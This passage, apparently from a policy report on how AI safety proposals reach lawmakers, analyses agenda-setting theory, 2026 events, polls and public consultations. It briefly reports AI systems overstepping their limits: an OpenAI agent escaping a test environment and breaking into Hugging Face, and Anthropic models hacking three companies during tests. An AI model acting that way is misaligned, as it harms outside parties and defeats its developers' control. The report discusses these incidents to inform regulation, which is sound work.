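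Attention to a problem doesn't automatically lead to policy. In Signé's summary of Birkland's work, an event has more effect where the public already takes an interest, its causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to act on it. In *After Disaster*, Birkland found that the highly visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a spill clean-up law. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

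The history of the US Food and Drug Administration shows one way to prepare. Congress created the agency in its modern form in 1938, after an untested medicine killed patients, and expanded its powers in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Segal and Baumgartner, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that the agency spent much of the time between these laws building up its staff and the scientific case for stronger regulation. When thalidomide made drug safety urgent, officials already had a detailed idea of what a stronger agency should do.

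### Does public attention lead Congress?

An event can come to officials' attention directly or through the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested the public route for AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used keyword lists to mark which messages concerned innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, or competition with other countries. A message could fit more than one category.

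Schiff counted the messages by week and used time-series models, which allow for each week's count tending to resemble the last. A typical rise in public tweeting (one standard deviation) went with 1.49 extra congressional tweets in the same week, 22 per cent above the average. The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics (not statistically significant) and close to zero for competition. Congress had little effect on public tweeting, with rises of 1 to 3 per cent. A second model, covering effects over the following weeks, gave similar results.

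Schiff concludes that the public leads lawmakers' attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethics. The finding about ethics is less well supported than the other two. Only about 5 per cent of the public tweets touched on ethics, against 19 per cent on innovation, so the ethics estimate is based on less data. The gap between 13 and 20 per cent could also be due to chance. Congress did become interested in ethics without much prompting from the hashtag's users, and the share of its AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years.

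The study has other limits. It did not account for focusing events, which could have prompted the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. And tweeting about an issue takes a legislator less effort than almost any other form of attention, so the results are weak evidence about hearings or votes.

An earlier experiment suggests that legislators respond to ethical arguments put to them directly. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how state legislators engaged with different messages about AI policy. Compared with a control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Advocates of AI safety measures therefore have some reason to approach legislators directly instead of relying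 on public discussion to reach them.

### Mythos and the July break-ins

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how quickly the Trump administration changed course. It had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws, but by June it had issued an executive order on evaluating frontier models. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. The administration lifted the controls within weeks.

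Punctuated equilibrium predicts this sequence of neglect followed by an abrupt response. It also predicts that the president would move before Congress, because he needs fewer people to agree. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the export controls were wise, but he objects that the government improvised. It had to rely on powers that nobody had designed for AI, and it gave the company no due process.

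Mythos helped an existing effort in Congress. Republican representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who joined him, wrote that Mythos had motivated her. Politicians' accounts of their own motives can be self-serving, but hers is more credible because she had to accept limits on state laws, which many in her party oppose.

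Timing alone is weaker evidence. Mythos may have helped SB 315 in Illinois, where the Senate released the bill for consideration on 7 May, within weeks of the model's announcement. But Edly-Allen had already filed the original proposal in February, and the bill's House sponsor cited other incidents.

The July incidents, described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), were more like the accidents that Birkland studied because they had identifiable victims. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the intruder was one of its own AI agents, which had escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a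 misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

Organised groups were quick to use the news. By the end of July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter saying that society might need the option to buy time, and watchdog groups had asked Congress to investigate. Members of Congress introduced bills on testing models and shutting them down. The incident drew attention to such bills but did not prompt all of them. Senator Mark Warner introduced his on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, so he must have been working on it before he knew whose agent was responsible.

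Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says the Hugging Face break-ins were one of the two events that did most to build support in Congress for acting on AI. That is plausible, but Wiblin advocates strong regulation and doesn't say how many members changed their minds. He also thinks Congress still lacks the votes to override a presidential veto of strong rules, and would need another shock at least as great to get them.

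### AI in the November midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes further, calling data centres "a top issue" for a majority.

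Other polls seem to contradict this. CBS News (2026) found that voters who had to choose one issue most often picked the economy, followed by the state of democracy. The same two issues ranked highest in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal put AI last among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

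| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC | Rate the importance of data centres to their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| CBS | Rate the importance of government corruption | About 90% at least a major factor |
| CBS | Choose the most important issue from a list | Economy first, democracy second |
| AP | Name the top issue facing the country | Most named the economy or democracy |
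| Cygnal | Say what drove their vote | 1% AI, the lowest of all options |

The results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues "major" but can choose only one as the most important. The NBC figure of 56 per cent shows that the subject mattered to many people, but not how it ranked against other issues, and corruption and the cost of living scored about 90 per cent on a similar question. Wiblin's estimate that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against the governing party is consistent with all of these polls, but none of them establishes it.

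The NBC question is also weak evidence about AI safety. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the figures as answers about data centres alone, and 76 per cent of voters in the same poll would oppose a new one in their community. Many were worried about electricity bills, water and jobs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) does link views on data centres to views on AI, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But opposing a local data centre doesn't show whether a voter wants outsiders to audit AI developers.

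Opponents of data centre development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Mills counts. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the webinar where Buchanan spoke that areas which voted for restrictions differed little by party. Data centres also featured in candidates' campaigns. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on them.

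The election may affect AI policy most by changing which party holds the majority, and so who chairs the committees and decides which subjects get hearings. Incoming Democratic chairs would have that power even if AI had moved no votes. The polls also offer some reassurance that acting on AI is unlikely to lose a politician support. Buchanan found that voters placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

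### Telling interest from commitment

Attention can mislead a proposal's supporters. It can fade before anyone makes a decision, as it did with Social Security between 1941 and 1943. Attention to AI had not faded by November 2026, but much of it had shifted to chip exports. A controversy over Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China dominated Lau and colleagues' November roundup, and lawmakers were negotiating export limits. An advocate of outside audits might have counted this as growing support for AI regulation, although none of it brought an audit law closer.

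Attention to a problem can also help a rival remedy. After the Hugging Face break-in, some members of Congress proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Nvidia and its partners instead cited the break-in as evidence that defenders need open tools, because Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of a Chinese model that anyone can download. Some supporters of audits or shutdown powers would like to restrict such models. The more attention an event attracts, the more groups have reason to present their own proposal as the solution.

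Finally, officials can pay close attention to a problem without deciding what to do about it. Social Security had hearings and even committee approval in the 1940s, but no major law followed. Senior Democrats have promised investigations into AI companies, chip sales and data centres, and these may reveal a good deal. But a hearing on what went wrong at a company doesn't require anyone to choose a remedy, so under the definition in the first section it would not count as serious consideration of any particular proposal.

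The best test of an official's commitment is how much they give up to act. Jones and colleagues observe that each step towards a law is harder than the one before, so a politician who takes a later step has usually given up more. The table applies this test to five things an official can offer.

| What the official offers | Evidence of interest | Evidence of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A hearing about an incident | A dated committee session on a particular text |
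| Staff | A meeting with advocates | Someone assigned to draft or amend the text |
| Political support | A speech or a place in a caucus | A concession that annoys allies |
| Control | A claim that the subject belongs to their committee | Agreement to share it with another committee |
| Administration | An announcement | A change in the procedure that carries it out |

By these standards, much of what happened after the election showed only interest. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Joining requires little of members, and a caucus cannot approve bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own control of the subject. They evidently think AI is important but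 are less willing to give up power so that Congress can deal with it.

Texas shows why officials' announcements should be checked. Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still going out. The state shut down the automatic system that issued them only because the group had checked. The shutdown was better evidence of commitment than the governor's statement.

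An official can also be committed to solving a problem without being committed to a given solution, as in Øvald's account of the Norwegian oil fund. A supporter of audits who meets a worried legislator should therefore ask whether the legislator would include audits in a bill, who would write the clause, and what the legislator would give up to keep it. If nobody in the office is drafting anything, the supporter can offer a draft. Wiblin advises people to write such drafts before the next shock, because he expects the legislators who join the debate afterwards to know much less about AI than those working on it now.

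## Shaping a proposal that officials can adopt

A draft written before the next shock is useful only if officials could adopt it. Kingdon found that the ideas which lasted among specialists tended to meet five criteria, listed here as Cairney and Zahariadis summarise them:

1. *Technical feasibility*: the proposal would work if a government put it into effect.
2. *Value acceptability*: it fits the values of the specialists in the field.
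3. *Tolerable cost*: the expected cost is bearable, which often means a "slimmed down" version of the original idea.
4. *Public acceptability*: the public, or an important section of it, would accept the proposal.
5. *Receptive politicians*: elected officials have a reasonable chance of taking it up.

The last two are forecasts. Specialists may trim or drop an idea because of how they expect voters and politicians to react, before either group has heard of it. If they guess wrong, they can drop a proposal that would have been popular.

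### What the criteria rest on

Kingdon drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health or transport. His interviewees screened proposals as part of their jobs, so they were well placed to say what they looked for. They were less able to judge how much each criterion improved an idea's chances, and his list does not weight the criteria.

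A review by Jones and colleagues found 311 applications of Kingdon's framework from 2000 to 2014, covering at least 65 countries. But Cairney complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) that most of this work uses the framework superficially, so the number of studies is weak evidence that the criteria hold.

Individual cases give partial support. Zahariadis compared privatisation in Britain, France and Germany, and found that technical feasibility was less of an obstacle in British telecoms than on the railways, which helps explain why one government's approach had different effects in the two industries. In research on American states and cities, one team defined feasibility partly as compatibility with federal policy. Kingdon had no reason to include this condition because he studied the federal government, but it applies to state AI laws, which Congress could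 override.

Two exceptions suggest that the criteria apply only in normal times and in particular political systems. In Britain, the political scientist Peter Hall found that during rare crises the old ideas and their supporters lost their standing, and the usual tests of feasibility stopped applying. In China, Zhu found that a politically acceptable proposal could gain attention *because* the bureaucracy had no routine way to carry it out. The criteria are therefore more useful for anticipating objections than for predicting adoption.

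### Softening up

Few proposals meet all five criteria when someone first suggests them. Kingdon used the term *softening up* for the long process in which specialists float an idea, hear the reactions, redraft it and float it again. According to the passage that the University of Utah reproduces, they try out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in bills, and most change comes from recombining existing elements rather than from wholly new ones. A failed bill can still be useful, because its supporters learn who objects and to which clause.

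Advocates have to get officials used to an idea as well as revise the proposal. Officials who reject an unfamiliar idea may accept it after hearing colleagues discuss it for several years, even if the text has hardly changed.

How long this takes is unclear. According to Cairney, Kingdon's comparison with biological evolution suggests slow progress, perhaps over decades, whereas Smith likens ideas to chameleons that can adapt quickly. The Illinois audit duty was closer to the faster pace, taking two years from the policy paper of July 2024 to the governor's signature. It probably helped that outside audits of company accounts were already familiar.

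A government can save time by importing a solution that another government has already tested and argued over, which Cairney calls a "pre-softened" solution. But the importing government may lack the conditions that made the solution work elsewhere. Most countries agreed to the same package of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, yet few had the political conditions to adopt them fully, and in some countries almost nothing happened.

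According to Cairney, successful policy entrepreneurs tell a persuasive story about the problem, have a feasible solution ready before the problem gets attention, and adapt to the kind of opportunity available. Tobacco control campaigners, for example, combined the medical evidence with appeals about harm to children, estimated the economic cost of smoking, and answered the claimed right to smoke with a right to clean air.

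He warns against bombarding officials with evidence before they have accepted a way of seeing the problem. But in Schiff and Schiff's experiment on state legislators, expert information raised engagement with AI policy almost as much as stories did. The advice is compatible with this result if officials respond to one well-chosen message but not to a large number of reports.

The third habit depends on the size of the government. In Washington a policy entrepreneur mostly waits for an opening, but in a small government one person can influence the problem, the solution and the politics together. London's mayor, for example, both argued for a road congestion charge and was the official who decided whether to adopt it. Openings are also somewhat predictable. A study of Canada found that elections were their most frequent source, so someone with a federal AI proposal would do well to have the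 text ready when a new Congress meets.

Cairney built this account around people who succeeded, so it can't show how far these habits raise the odds.

### Five design choices

Specialists usually soften a proposal by changing its design. Five design choices matter for most regulatory proposals, and they are easiest to make in the order below because earlier choices limit later ones.

**Narrow or broad scope.** A narrow proposal is cheaper, quicker to draft and likely to provoke fewer opponents. A broad one closes gaps and can attract allies by giving more groups something they want. The Illinois act covers only frontier developers, a small group that includes two companies that supported it. A law covering every business that uses AI would have given thousands of firms a reason to object. But a small company might one day build an equally dangerous model and fall outside the act.

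**A proposal can use an existing agency or create a new one.** An existing agency already has staff, a budget and legal powers, so it can start sooner. When Congress wanted stricter control of medicines in 1962, it could strengthen the Food and Drug Administration instead of creating a regulator. Howlett and colleagues, whose work Signé summarises, treat a government's existing policy instruments as a separate influence that can help or constrain what it does next. An existing agency may give AI lower priority than the duties it knows best. A new agency can hire people who specialise in AI, but its supporters must find money for it and overcome resistance from officials who would lose control. A new office inside an existing department is a common compromise.

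A bill can fix a threshold in the law or direct an agency to set one. If a law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, legislators know what they are voting for, and a company can check whether the law applies to it. But training methods improve, and a later model could be just as capable with a tenth of the computation. Letting an agency set and revise the threshold keeps the law current, but makes it less predictable and moves part of the political fight to the agency. In the United States, delegation also requires careful drafting, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A bill can combine the two approaches by setting an initial number and expressly allowing an agency to change it.

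**A binding duty or disclosure.** Disclosure rules make a company publish or report what it does but don't require it to change. Legislators can therefore require disclosure before they know what good practice looks like, and they may learn that from the reports. A binding duty changes conduct directly, but someone has to specify the right conduct, and companies will fight it harder. The Illinois audit duty falls between the two, since an outsider holds developers to safety measures they chose themselves.

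An expiry date on a law can win over a doubtful legislator, and it forces a review after the technology has changed. But supporters then need a second majority to keep the law. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. Supporters who fear inaction are better served by a compulsory review, which leaves the law in force if nobody acts. Expiry dates suit emergency powers better, because the greater danger there is that a government will keep the powers too long.

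Drafters can win support for one provision by conceding on another. A legislator who dislikes a binding duty might accept one that applies only to large developers or expires after five years.

### Turning an idea into something an official can use

Most people can agree that AI companies should report serious incidents, but officials can't carry out that idea until somebody writes statutory text, names the office responsible, estimates the cost and identifies the legal authority.

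Writing the text exposes disagreements that the slogan hides, because the text has to define an incident, specify who must report it, set a deadline and attach a penalty. Drafters can test a definition against the break-ins of July 2026, which all began while developers were testing models. A definition limited to publicly released models could miss them, while one that covered every unexpected action in a test would overwhelm the office with trivial reports. A workable definition might cover any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without the system owner's permission, whether or not the developer has released the model.

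The office named to receive reports needs the skill to understand them and the power to act on them. If a proposal names only "the government" as the recipient, several departments may claim the job or all of them may avoid it. Supporters should consult an office before naming it, because officials who first learn of a new duty from a published bill have little reason to welcome it.

A rough cost estimate needs only a few assumptions. If 15 developers each filed ten reports a year, and an analyst needed a week to examine each one, the office would have 150 weeks of work, or about three full-time analysts. These figures are invented, but a budget official can correct them more easily than start from nothing. The Congressional Budget Office prepares its own estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so an unrealistic figure will probably not last.

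Legal authority determines who can act, and how soon. If an agency already has the power to demand reports, it may not need a new law. If it doesn't, an executive order may not be enough, and the government may have to improvise, as it did with export controls on Fable 5. Even if a state passes a bill, federal law or the Constitution may prevent the state from enforcing it.

Shaping a proposal resembles what Valin and Huitema call "transcoding". In their study of European water policy, which Signé summarises, experts alternated between asking what would work technically and how governments could carry it out politically. A proposal's supporters should expect to make several versions.

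### Three AI proposals compared

The table applies Kingdon's criteria to three proposals for US law. *Incident reporting* would require frontier developers to tell a government office about serious failures. *Licensing* would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved it. A *ban on superintelligence* would forbid anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The ratings are judgements made for this comparison, as of late 2026.

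| Criterion | Incident reporting | Licensing before release | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | High: needs a clear definition and a competent office | Medium: needs tests that reliably detect dangerous models | Low: needs a measurable limit that developers would hit before reaching superintelligence |
| Specialists' values | Good fit: many fields already learn from reported failures | Divided: some see a basic safeguard, others a barrier to new competitors | Sharply divided: depends on how likely specialists think a catastrophe is |
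| Cost | Low: a small office and some company time | High: many expert examiners, and delayed products | Modest for the budget, possibly enormous in lost benefits |
| Public acceptance | Probably high, though few voters would notice | Probably fairly high: people know the principle from medicines | Uncertain: depends on whether voters expect to lose useful products |
| Receptive politicians | High in some states: California and New York have enacted versions | Limited: strong federal rules could meet a veto | Low: the same veto problem, and leading companies openly aim to build it |

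Incident reporting rates highest on all or nearly all rows. The comparison between the other two is much less certain, because several of the ratings depend on choices that Kingdon's list leaves open.

The entry in the row on values depends on who counts as a specialist. Researchers who study catastrophic risk, engineers at AI companies and lawyers who advise regulators would rate licensing differently. Kingdon could speak of a policy community in health because its members had argued with one another for years. Specialists in AI policy come from several fields, so an analyst who consults only one group will mistake its values for those of all the specialists.

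A licensing office would cost the federal government little. If 15 developers each released four models a year, and five examiners spent two months on each model, the office would need about 50 examiners. The wait would be a larger burden on companies and their customers. Estimates of a ban's cost depend almost entirely on what people expect superintelligence to do, and will range from ruinous among those who expect it to cure diseases to small among those who expect it to kill people.

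A third judgement is how to combine the rows. If strengths can offset weaknesses, licensing does reasonably well, since its principle is familiar and its tests could improve. If one serious failure is enough to rule out a proposal, the veto alone rules out licensing and the ban for now, and the other ratings hardly matter. Adding up scores would hide this choice. It is better for two people with different views to rate the proposals separately, then discuss the rows where they disagree.

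The ratings can also change quickly. In March 2026 an analyst would probably have given a low score to any proposal that relied on the Trump administration to stop the use of an AI model. In June the administration stopped the use of Fable 5. Hall's work on crises supports this too, so a low score today is a poor reason not to draft proposals for licensing or a ban. Supporters of a low-scoring proposal should still expect to wait, and should use the time to improve its weakest rows, for example by developing better tests.

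### When compromise removes the purpose

Each change that makes a proposal easier to adopt may also make it less useful. Illinois adopted the audit idea but left out independent tests of the models, so a supporter who mainly worried about dangerous models could fairly say that the adopted version didn't serve its purpose. Vagueness can also make a proposal less useful. British governments enthusiastically backed "prevention", meaning earlier help to reduce later demand on public services, but Cairney notes that they seldom discussed how to deliver it. He warns that the opportunity to act on an idea can pass before governments settle anything beyond a broad commitment.

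A weak first law can be strengthened later, as its defenders usually reply, but this can take a decade or more. American drug regulation and Social Security both began small and grew. The second big step in drug regulation took 24 years and a disaster, and Social Security's followed a decade of almost no progress. Successes like these may also make strengthening look more common than it is, because weak laws that stayed weak are less likely to be remembered as first steps.

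Some entrepreneurs plan the steps from the start. Johannesson and Qvist, in Signé's summary, describe "sequential attention", in which supporters advance a reform piece by piece so that officials commit to each part before they can see the full change. The method works best where arrangements are temporary or where the entrepreneur has influence over how the process is run. Neither is typical of a legislature, where opponents can look up what a bill's supporters have written elsewhere. The method is also open to objection on principle, because it works by hiding from decision makers what they are deciding. Supporters can avoid that problem by openly presenting a law as a first step, but this gives opponents a reason to resist even that step.

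The disagreement is about whether a weak law makes a stronger one more likely. It can do so by producing evidence, training officials and getting companies used to regulation. It can also make a stronger law less likely, if legislators feel they have dealt with the subject or if companies that have paid to comply resist further change. The law's design affects which happens. An incident-reporting law makes licensing easier to pass later if it creates a permanent office and publishes its findings. But if it keeps every report secret and forbids further regulation for ten years, licensing becomes harder to achieve than if the legislature had passed nothing.

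Supporters can protect a bill's purpose by deciding, before negotiations begin, which clause they will not give up. For incident reporting, it might be the duty to report failures during testing, because the July break-ins began there. They can then compromise on the deadline, the size of the fine or the choice of office, and withdraw their support if negotiators remove that clause. If they don't decide this early, they are likely to compare each concession only with the previous draft, and after a series of small losses they can end up defending a bill they would have rejected at the start.

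## Putting a proposal before government: consultations and evidence

Once supporters have a workable draft, they have to get it to someone who can use it. The most open way is a public consultation, in which a government invites anyone interested to comment. When a US federal agency proposes a binding rule, it generally has to invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. A request for information gives commenters less leverage, because the government asks for ideas before it has proposed anything and can ignore the answers.

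### Ten thousand comments and ninety actions

The Trump administration used a request for information to prepare its AI Action Plan. In January 2025 the president ordered his staff to produce the plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then took comments from 6 February to 15 March and received 10,068 submissions.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of them to individuals. About 95 per cent of those concerned copyright, and more than 90 per cent were very short and offered nothing of substance. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain policy ideas, and counted 4,784 separate recommendations in them, an average of between six and seven per organisation. The plan,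 published on 23 July, contained just over 90 recommended actions.

Dividing 90 by 4,784 gives 1.9 per cent, but this isn't an adoption rate because many of the recommendations ask for the same thing. For example, requests to fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, appear in IFP's summary under both basic science and infrastructure. A single action in the plan could satisfy dozens of organisations, but the calculation would count only one of their requests as granted.

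Other recommendations conflicted with each other. Some organisations wanted the government to extend export controls to more chips, while others wanted it to reduce the burden of the existing controls on American companies. The drafters also limited the plan to actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets, which excluded many requests, including any for a new law, however good.

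Some of the 90 actions came from the administration rather than the comments, so the 90 are not a subset of the 4,784. The plan is also advisory, and an agency can decline to carry out an action, so an action can appear in the plan without being adopted.

Estimating how much the comments changed the plan would require a count of distinct requests and some idea of what the plan would have contained if nobody had commented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 4,784 recommendations came down to 500 distinct requests, of which 300 were within the plan's scope. If the plan granted 60 of these, the adoption rate would be 20 per cent. If the administration would have done 40 of the 60 anyway, the comments changed the result for only 20 requests, or about 7 per cent of the 300.

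### Which requests appeared in the plan

A comparison by subject is more informative than a single rate. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. Subtracting IFP's count of 9,313 individuals from the total also leaves 755, so IFP probably set aside 34 organisations whose submissions contained few ideas. The table summarises the comparison.

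| Subject | In the comments | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and job training | Very common | Included |
| Energy and data centres | Common | Included, with looser environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
| Technical standards | Many supported the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | More work for NIST, and a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
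| Copyright | Raised by nearly all individuals and many organisations | Absent |
| A national privacy law | Common | Absent |
| Limits on high-risk uses | Common | Absent, apart from some work by NIST |
| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority, with its own executive order |
| Past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission | Not a notable theme | A review, to remove burdens on AI companies |

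The number of people making a request didn't decide the outcome. Copyright was by far the most common subject in the comments, but the White House's *AI Action Plan* (2025) doesn't mention it. The president discussed copyright in his speech on the day of the plan's release, but mostly to argue against strict enforcement. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, a provision that had more to do with a recent fight in Congress than with the comments.

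The administration already favoured most of the requests that made it into the plan. For example, Trump had signed orders on AI education before the plan came out. The comparison therefore shows that commenters and the White House agreed, but not that the comments caused the agreement. IAPP also relied on its own reading of the main trends and did not count how often commenters made each request.

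Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, looked at who had asked for what. They read 45 submissions closely and ran all 10,068 through a language model. The model discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and gave each of the remaining 9,583 up to two labels from a list of six, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". A second model gave the same label about 85 per cent of the time, so the totals are approximate. The civil society category is also very broad, with 9,318 submissions, including those from private individuals, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

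The close reading is more useful than the totals. Technology companies largely agreed on investment in energy and computing, and many wanted federal law to override state AI laws. They disagreed about oversight. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed first, while Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted the government to require developers to test their models for national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Civil rights groups wanted legally enforceable audits for bias, and a way for people harmed by an AI system to seek redress.

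Commenters split along similar lines over outside audits, which Illinois later made compulsory. IFP found recommendations for testing by developers, independent auditors or both, whereas IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory third-party audits. The plan does not require audits, but it supports research into how AI systems work and better ways to evaluate them, which other commenters had requested. AI safety proposals for the government to fund or study something thus did better than proposals for it to restrict companies.

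The plan includes infrastructure and training, which both companies and civil society supported, and leaves out limits on high-risk uses, which lacked that shared support. This could reflect industry influence, but does not prove it. The plan also leaves out a national privacy law, but that would have needed Congress, so its absence is weak evidence of who had influence. Carvão and colleagues finished their paper in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, so they could not compare the requests with the result.

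### How the drafter used the comments

After leaving the White House, Dean Ball, who wrote most of the plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a small number of comments were extremely useful. He gave the example of specific, practical suggestions about power for data centres, which helped him learn a subject he did not know well. He also wanted a section on agriculture, and dairy farmers' groups sent comments, but he did not find enough ideas he felt sure about.

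The timing left little room for the rest. By late April, some six weeks after comments closed, the draft was about 75 per cent the same as the final version. Ball had done most of his research before he joined the government. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he recalled getting unsolicited advice from strangers and from people he had last seen at high school, and sometimes having 20 minutes or an hour to settle a complicated question. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas, and that people who work there need to arrive with ideas already worked out.

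Ball then spent about two and a half months, longer than the consultation had been open, with the agencies that would carry out the plan. He sent each agency the sections that concerned it, negotiated over the wording, and visited some in person to win over their leaders. To prepare, he used AI to predict officials' objections. The process gave agencies, unlike commenters, a chance to change or block an action.

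His account is one participant's recollection, and he has an interest in presenting the process as well run. But the dates support his main point that anyone whose idea needed months of development after March had missed the opportunity. A useful submission would have named an agency, an action within its existing powers, and the reason that action would work. Many of the organisations did at least name an agency. By IFP's count, about 12 per cent of the recommendations were aimed at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST.

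### Signs that a government will use the answers

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries. In the American one, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked in 2024 for comments on models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
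| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Time open | About nine weeks | About one week | About five weeks |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (74%) |
| From closing to next document | Over five months | Six days | About four months |
| Account of how officials used comments | A detailed interim response | A general statement that comments had improved the text | None |

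The Colombian ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. But it published the final text six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which few people could answer fully. Its report mentioned the consultation but did not show what effect it had.

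Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems too harsh on Australia given their own evidence. The Australian government held a town hall and 11 roundtables, invited written submissions, and then published a response that linked particular concerns to particular measures. One measure, a temporary expert group to design safeguards, responded to submissions calling for specialist oversight. The US government can fairly be criticized for not publishing an explanation, but that doesn't prove officials ignored the comments.

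The comparison suggests checking, before spending weeks on a submission, whether the timetable leaves officials time to rewrite the document and whether the same body explained how it used comments last time. For example, the expert group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) published an explanation of how it used more than 60 responses to its draft.

An agency's explanation of a rule can also mislead, because citing a comment shows that someone dealt with it, but not that it changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes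 this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court.

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. These results cast doubt on the theory that AI companies win over regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence.

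But companies may supply evidence in other ways. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, and they did not measure whether any comment changed a decision. The earlier research they review, on federal rules in general, found that businesses have more influence than other commenters. If that holds for AI, citing more research is not enough to match businesses' influence.

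### Does evidence change what officials do?

Governments sometimes set up a body specifically to gather evidence. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had created committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports. The reports discussed benefits more than risks, and the risks they covered only partly matched those in the research literature. Some of the mismatch may reflect different priorities, because the researchers come mostly from human–computer interaction and used a list of risks drawn largely from that and neighbouring fields. Still, the committees often discussed risks only briefly, although they had the time and the instructions to look at the evidence.

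Experiments can test the effect of evidence more directly. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities. In their first experiment, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in return for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and valued large studies more than small ones. After learning the result, most changed their estimate of the programmes' effect, though about a quarter did not.

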